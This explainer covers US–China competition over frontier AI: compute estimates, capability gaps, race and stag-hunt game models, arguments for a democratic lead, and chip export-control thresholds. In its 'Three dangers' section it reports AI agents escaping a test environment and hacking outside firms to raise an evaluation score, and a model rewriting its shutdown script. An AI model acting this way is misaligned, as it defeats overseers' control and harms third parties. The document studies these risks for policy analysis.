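# How states might govern transformative AI: arms control, cooperation and competition between the United States and China

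## What the United States and China are competing over

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each country treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Both governments count on AI for economic growth and military strength, though they also warn of its dangers. Proposals from officials, companies and scholars range from winning the rivalry outright to ending it by treaty.

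Much of the debate concerns AI that does not exist yet. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, because millions of cheap digital workers no smarter than people might remake an economy. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so an American official who mentions SI may mean only today's AI industry.

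A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Compute means the chips and computing operations used to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (2025) is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 24 times as much.

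### Why chips are scarce and countable

Algorithms and data can be emailed across a border, but chips must be manufactured, and very few factories can make chips good enough to train a frontier model. These chips combine a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the die with data. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to print the densest circuits, and few firms have mastered the delicate process of stacking memory. Epoch AI also considers the packaging that joins dies and memory critical. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does this packaging for the leading designs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and chips from the American designer Nvidia supply over 60% of the world's AI compute.

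Analysts add up different models of AI chip by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide each chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

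China's computing power is hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. As Epoch AI notes, these figures leave out chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit.

### Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

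The United States is far ahead in compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The gap is wider in new production, partly because American export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the rated performance.

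Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its 2026 comparison, American developers have led the index continuously since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The same data show that models trained with very different amounts of compute can be similarly capable. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and xAI's Grok 3 came out within weeks of each other in early 2025 and scored almost the same, although Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train.

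Government testers found similar lags in 2026. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, in December 2025. The gap was smaller in hacking, where Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rated GLM-5.2 level with the best models of four months earlier.

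China's official press prefers to express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that leading models now mostly get right, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of scores bunching near the top of easy tests, but it usually compares only released models, and American companies may hold back stronger ones.

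The two countries' relative positions were still changing as the year ended. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, fell from third in the world on one ranking in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. The US government was also tightening its chip rules and acting against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Moonshot expected the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. A day later, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months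 behind.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that China's current lag may be the wrong measure for anyone who wants American companies to slow down, and ask what the gap would be during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If most of it is derived, a slower American frontier would slow China as well, but if most of it is homegrown, China would catch up and pass the United States. Much of the later argument over pacing depends on this split, which nobody has measured well.

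China is particularly strong in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. CAISI judged that China's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But it estimates that six leading Chinese developers together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

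Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or control how they are used. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. By late 2026 this had begun to worry people in China too. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires a separate approval before it releases the weights of a model it has cleared for its own online service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In October China's commerce ministry had proposed requiring government approval before anyone shares frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm over this proposal was overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but they noted that it creates an approval process a later government could use.

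### Three dangers

The proposals for governing AI between states answer three fears, and they differ largely in which one they put first.

One concern is that a rival could become dominant. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every rival, and AI might provide one through new weapons, cyberattacks or sheer economic power. A lead of seven months seems too short for that. It would matter more if AI took over improving AI and progress sped up sharply, because the leader could then pull away while the follower was still catching up with the previous year's model.

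Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. There are small precedents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. ChinaTechNews reports that in a Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs, and in 12% with the provider's filters switched on. The damage so far has been slight, but the fear is that the same behaviour in systems far more capable than their overseers could end in human extinction.

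The remaining danger is misuse by small groups, such as a terrorist cell that engineers a pandemic or criminals with the hacking skills of an intelligence agency. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that AI already lets certain groups carry out complex hacking, and he named the American models Claude and GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.

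The remedies conflict. States that fear a rival's dominance have reason to develop AI quickly, even though the risk of losing control of it is a reason to wait. Securing the weights of powerful models would hinder terrorists, but it would also leave the technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, which other states fear.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to feel safe make its rival less safe. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. It can arise even when neither side wants war. One state builds up its forces as a precaution, the other cannot be sure the buildup is defensive and responds with its own, and both end up poorer and less safe than before. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when observers cannot tell whether a state is preparing to attack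 or to defend itself.

AI comes close to meeting the second condition. A data centre that trains a model for drug research can also train one for cyberwar, and the building looks the same from outside. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers patch them or intruders exploit them. So when American companies build larger data centres to stay ahead of China, officials in Beijing have reason to see a threat, and China's drive for self-reliance in chips looks to officials in Washington like preparation for a contest. It is harder to say whether attack has the advantage, because the same tools help both attackers and defenders in a cyber conflict.

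The idea applies only to states that would settle for safety. If one government wants to dominate the other, its rival is right to be suspicious and reassurance will not help. Americans who favour racing tend to believe that China's leaders want this dominance, and many Chinese analysts believe the same of the US government.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Two small games illustrate much of what the dispute is about. In each, two states can either restrain their frontier AI development or race. A state gets 60 points if both restrain and share the benefits safely, 100 if it wins a race and dominates, 20 if its rival wins, and 0 if AI escapes control, which ruins both. These points are invented, and only their order matters. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race without disaster is worth (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 points on average. The chance of disaster is *q*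 if one state races alone and *r* if both race, when each has less time for care.

| What happens | Value to the state | Low danger (*q* = 10%, *r* = 20%) | High danger (*q* = 50%, *r* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 100 × (1 − *q*) | 90 | 50 |
| Both race | 60 × (1 − *r*) | 48 | 24 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 20 × (1 − *q*) | 18 | 10 |

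When the danger is low, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 90 from racing and 60 from restraint if its rival holds back, and 48 from racing and 18 from restraint if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 48 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. Axios describes the AI companies the same way, none of which believes it can risk slowing down alone.

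When the danger is high, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. A state that expects the other to show restraint now does best to restrain itself, which yields 60 rather than the 50 it would get by racing. If it expects the other to race, it does best to race too, for 24 rather than 10. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects.

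The game changes at *q* = 40%, where racing alone is worth exactly as much as shared restraint (100 × (1 − *q*) = 60). Beliefs about the prize can also change the game. If the danger is low but winning is worth only 60, perhaps because the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and copies the technology within a year, racing alone yields 54. That is less than the 60 from restraint, so the game is a stag hunt. If the prize is worth 200, racing alone yields 100 even at a 50% risk of ruin, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about chips and models and still recommend opposite policies, because one of them thinks the prize is larger or the danger smaller.

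The games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is complying doesn't help, because a state does best by cheating while its rival complies. The agreement therefore needs enforcement. Cheating gains 30 points, so the penalty must exceed 30, or 60 if inspectors catch only half of all cheats. A guaranteed penalty of 35 for whichever state breaks the agreement first would cut the value of racing alone from 90 to 55, turning the game into a stag hunt.

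If the points are counted each year, the threat of retaliation can take the place of a penalty. A state that cheats gains 30 points for a year undetected, then loses 12 for each year of mutual racing that follows, so cheating leaves it worse off if the racing lasts more than two and a half years. The threat does not deter cheating if the undetected year yields a decisive strategic advantage, because the rival can then no longer retaliate.

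In the stag hunt, each side prefers to keep the bargain if it is confident enough that the other will. If *t* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 60*t* + 10(1 − *t*) and racing is worth 50*t* + 24(1 − *t*), so restraint is better when *t* is above about 58%. Inspections that raise confidence above that threshold are enough, without any punishment. If both sides come to fear the technology more, with *q* at 70% and *r* at 80%, the threshold falls to about 17%.

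Suppose one government believes the low-danger column and the other believes the high-danger column. The first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too, although it would gladly have kept an agreement. Evidence that both governments accept about the danger may therefore help an agreement as much as any inspection clause.

### Arms control and five questions

Agreements of this kind have been called arms control since the Cold War. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined the term in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. The definition covers tacit understandings as well as treaties, and it does not require friendship or disarmament. Because most AI technology is in civilian hands, the definition has to be broadened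 slightly, to cooperation between potential enemies that limits weapons or dangerous technology.

Five questions show how such proposals differ. A workshop paper by ETH Zürich researcher Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives a worked example of most of them.

- What does the agreement limit? Finke supposes a ceiling on the compute that goes into training any one model. Such a ceiling slows progress without stopping it, because better algorithms and data go on improving models beneath it.
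- Who takes part? In his example the members of NATO and China sign, while some states with modest AI capability stay out. The more those outsiders can do, the less the signatories can safely give up.
- How do the parties check compliance? Chips and data centres are large enough to inspect. A better algorithm fits on a memory stick.
- What follows a breach? Some designs would let each signatory hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and switch it off. Finke assumes nothing so strong, and then the main deterrent is the damage to a cheat's reputation, a thin one if the prize is large.
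- How long does it last? Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for raising the ceiling, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. He takes the four months from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date: it is roughly the time an outsider would need to build one, and the signatories should have at least that long to respond.

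## Keeping a democratic lead over China

Many American officials and AI companies would rather win the competition with China than limit it. They want the United States and its allies to build the most advanced AI first and stay far enough ahead to set the rules for using it. Two essays from 2024 contain most of the argument for this policy.

### Aschenbrenner's race and Amodei's entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He forecast that AI would match people at complex knowledge work by about 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he called superintelligence a matter of national security and wrote that "the United States must win".

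In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrowing the term from a forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its military superiority to put pressure on them, and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that backed it, much as the American programme Atoms for Peace shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to competing with a superior foe. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

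The case for a lead has five premises, which Aschenbrenner states most fully.

1. The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated scientists would compress decades of weapons research into a few years.
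2. China could get there first. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected it to make enough chips of its own, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked.
3. An authoritarian victory could be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Obedient robots and AI surveillance would end that dependence.
4. A treaty would not hold. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could win everything.
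5. A comfortable lead makes the technology safer, because the leader can afford to slow down at dangerous moments.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious objection to the first premise, because a state that can still retaliate is not at anyone's mercy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei answers that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through propaganda and surveillance, without any clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. He grants that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also does not trust countermeasures such as defensive drones, because a state would need comparably powerful AI to make them work.

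Aschenbrenner's forecast about China has been only partly right. He thought electric power would limit the largest AI projects more than chips would. At the end of 2026, chips are still China's main constraint, yet its models trail American ones by only about seven months.

### The Action Plan and the 2028 scenarios

The Trump administration also wants a lead, but its stated aim is dominance itself, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly so that democracies have room to be careful. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, titled "Winning the Race" and published on 23 July 2025, opens with a statement by President Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy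 and security. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions under them, including a joint effort by the Commerce and State Departments and industry to export American AI.

Anthropic returned to the earlier argument in *2028* (2026), a policy paper dated 14 May that describes two ways the competition might stand in 2028. In both, transformative AI has arrived and compute is still the most important ingredient.

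In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up its own use of AI. As a result, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Chinese firms sell AI to little more than a few autocracies, and Washington can use its advantage to bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade.

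In the second scenario, American policymakers have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world. Chinese military hackers have gained deeper access to the infrastructure of the United States and most other countries.

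The contrast depends on China being unable to replace what it now gets from the United States. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia, producing 2% as much computing power in 2027, and quotes Chinese executives complaining about the chip shortage. Some observers expect scarcity to push Chinese labs to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers must run many experiments.

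These two scenarios leave out other possible outcomes, such as China catching up with its own chips or both governments slowing down together. The gap in the second scenario is close to the current one, while the first requires a lead of at least 12 months, more than even the nine months Ahmed thought possible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

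### How a lead buys time for safety

A lead improves safety if the leader can pause without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay, at a time when AI is already improving AI, to gain more assurance that the new systems are safe. After the delay, a leader that began 24 months ahead would still be 18 months ahead, one that began seven months ahead would be one month ahead, and one that began two months ahead would be four months behind. The leader could also keep working but move much of its compute from making models more capable to making them safer. Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on care.

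This arithmetic holds only if the rival keeps to its old pace and cannot steal the leader's work. A spy who copied the weights of the best model could wipe out the lead overnight, so Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to secure their laboratories before anything else.

Someone must also make the leading company pause, because a company that stopped alone for six months would lose ground to its American competitors long before it lost ground to China. Amodei proposes to solve this with a common legal framework for companies in democratic countries. But he says American policymakers have largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation that Anthropic has asked for.

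Computer security offers a small example of how a lead can help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But such a lead may be short, since AISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only four months behind in hacking.

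Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. CAISI found that when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse, but weak evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence.

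### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed with simple mathematics. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

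A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing to another team as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being tempted into a contest it might lose.

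With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 40%, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei would expect. Halving the enmity to 0.5 while keeping the lead at 0.3 also cuts it to 40%.

In this calculation, only the follower's enmity matters, so if the United States leads, the care it can take depends on how much China fears losing. A policy might widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but frighten China enough to raise its enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety would then fall from 0.6 to 0.45, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 55%. A coalition risks this result if it announces that it is seeking permanent superiority.

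If no team knows even its own capability, all *n* teams choose the same level of safety. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when *µ* = 1.

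| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, and a team that knows it is weak may gamble.

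In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute the finding about knowledge to the assumption that the smallest advantage guarantees victory. When luck also plays a part, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and it is often safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more everyone's safety depends on the loser's precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to cut more corners and each side relies on the other's care. Even if the United States led and was careful, it would still be exposed to a careless China, and the same would be true with the roles reversed.

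### The Manhattan Trap

The race model leaves out theft, sabotage and war, which are central to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper accepts two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. It then argues that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

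The first risk of trying to keep a lead is war. If an American superintelligence would end China's ability to retaliate, China has a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might try hacking or a limited conventional strike, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, though the buildings and their power use would reveal it. China might also hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race too close to leave time for precautions. The United States would have to keep out Chinese spies to preserve its lead, but doing so would give China more reason to attack.

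The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that one state could pull decisively ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, since slower progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. Fast progress also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A system able to defeat a great power's army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it.

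Even a superintelligence under human control might destroy the democracy that built it. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. They would also have built the system quickly and in secret, without public input.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their printed table gives 0 to a state that races alone and 2 to its restrained rival, but these two values must be swapped for the game to work as they describe it. With that correction, if *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so restraint is better whenever *t* is above about 11%.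 Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

The numbers are only illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state races. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and, if it holds back, a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers these outcomes equally ruinous, so it goes ahead. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something lowers the chance that China builds one to below 10%. The argument therefore still depends on how far each government can trust its information about the other.

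Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He writes that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous", and that states may try to disable each other's data centres. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. But China would have to trust a promise that nobody could any longer force the United States to keep. Amodei gives China further reason for doubt, since he wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

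Amodei wrote in January 2026 that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if democracies stopped developing powerful AI, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement to stop. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that a state which understood the danger would have little desire to cheat. They accept that detection would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with far less compute or across many scattered sites.

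Amodei shares the worry about democracies. He ranks those with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among possible abusers of the technology, and he would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Some critics reject the division into good and bad governments altogether. Current Affairs called his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objected that he was handing a terrible power to the American military. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm American national security, regardless of its ethics.

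Another criticism, made in *Against Aschenbrenner*, is that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps bring that struggle about, because it encourages governments to use military force and deterrence. Anthropic responds that China's armed forces already plan around AI and use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Military use does not prove that China is seeking domination, and the evidence about its wider aims is mixed.

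### Ding, Scharre and the finish line

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the idea of a "race" won by whoever builds the decisive system first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading these technologies through their economies, and that dominating a few leading industries matters much less.

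Ding draws on past industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the greater industrial power as machine tools and new manufacturing methods spread through its factories. Wellisz recalls that in the 1980s American policymakers feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. That did not happen, Ding argues, because the United States put computers to use more widely. He gives much of the credit in such cases to schools and universities that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, not only a scientific elite.

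The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares Ding's view to a marathon and the older theory to a sprint. If Ding is right, a seven-month lead at the frontier matters less than how soon hospitals, factories and small firms learn to use AI well. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

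Ding's account also weakens the case for hurrying. A six-month pause at the frontier matters little if adoption takes decades, and a rival that is a few months behind need not fear sudden defeat. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if AI spreads gradually, as earlier industrial technologies did, other states could probably keep up militarily, so the leader would gain no decisive advantage.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, identifies data, compute, talent and institutions as the battlegrounds of AI competition. Institutions matter because excellent models are of little use to an army unless it can buy them, test them and change how it fights. Scharre wants the democracies to prevail and supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. He also warns of a race to the bottom on safety, in which armed forces deploy unreliable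 systems because they fear that the other side will do so first.

Ding's theory has also met objections. Daniel Drezner titled his review in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025) "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Ding's evidence comes from a handful of industrial revolutions, and none of their technologies could help design its own successor. Those who favour a lead think AI will be able to do so. Amodei fears a runaway advantage in which each generation of AI builds the next, and Anthropic expects armed forces to field a new capability in "weeks, not years".

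Anthropic nevertheless accepts part of Ding's case. It says that calling the competition a race wrongly implies a finish line, and it lists four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. This framing makes its position less vulnerable to the Manhattan Trap, because a rival that is behind in a long contest has less cause to attack. It also makes second place sound less intolerable than it did in 2024. Anthropic still ranks intelligence first, but it concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world. Beijing's AI+ initiative already makes adoption a high priority.

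## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls are rules that ban the sale of certain technology abroad or require a license for it. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Most other plans for keeping a lead over China are still proposals, but these controls have been in force for four years, so there is evidence of their effects.

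### The supply chain the controls exploit

Companies in the United States and a few friendly countries dominate every stage of making an AI chip. American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence supply design software, ASML in the Netherlands builds lithography machines, and TSMC manufactures chips in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The foreign stages also depend on American technology. TSMC's factories, for example, use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

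The United States uses this dependence to regulate chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a foreign factory makes with American software or equipment can require an American licence. Washington can therefore forbid TSMC to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer even if the chip never enters the United States.

In *Chip War* (2022), published three days before the first controls, the historian Chris Miller describes how this chain developed. In his account, Soviet officials ordered their engineers to copy American chips exactly. The copies were always years out of date, because the originals kept improving and engineers could not learn from a stolen chip how to manufacture it reliably. Miller also describes how the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The Soviet precedent encourages supporters of controls, but China is a harder target because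 it has a huge civilian electronics industry, which the Soviet Union never had. Miller notes that China spends more each year on importing chips than on importing oil.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The controls restricted the equipment that Chinese factories would need to make logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean finer circuits), as well as any AI chip that exceeded two limits at once.

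One limit was on a chip's processing speed. BIS multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and now calls the result total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The other limit was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. It was set at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed.

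Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links between chips. According to a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), BIS concluded that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the bureau for relying on link speed, which manufacturers could easily understate or make adjustable, and for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

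In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The National Law Review explains that this limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, while the lowest limits for a chip of its class were 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 is slow at training, but it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so it is good at running trained models.

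| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Rules on sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Unrestricted until the 2023 revision |
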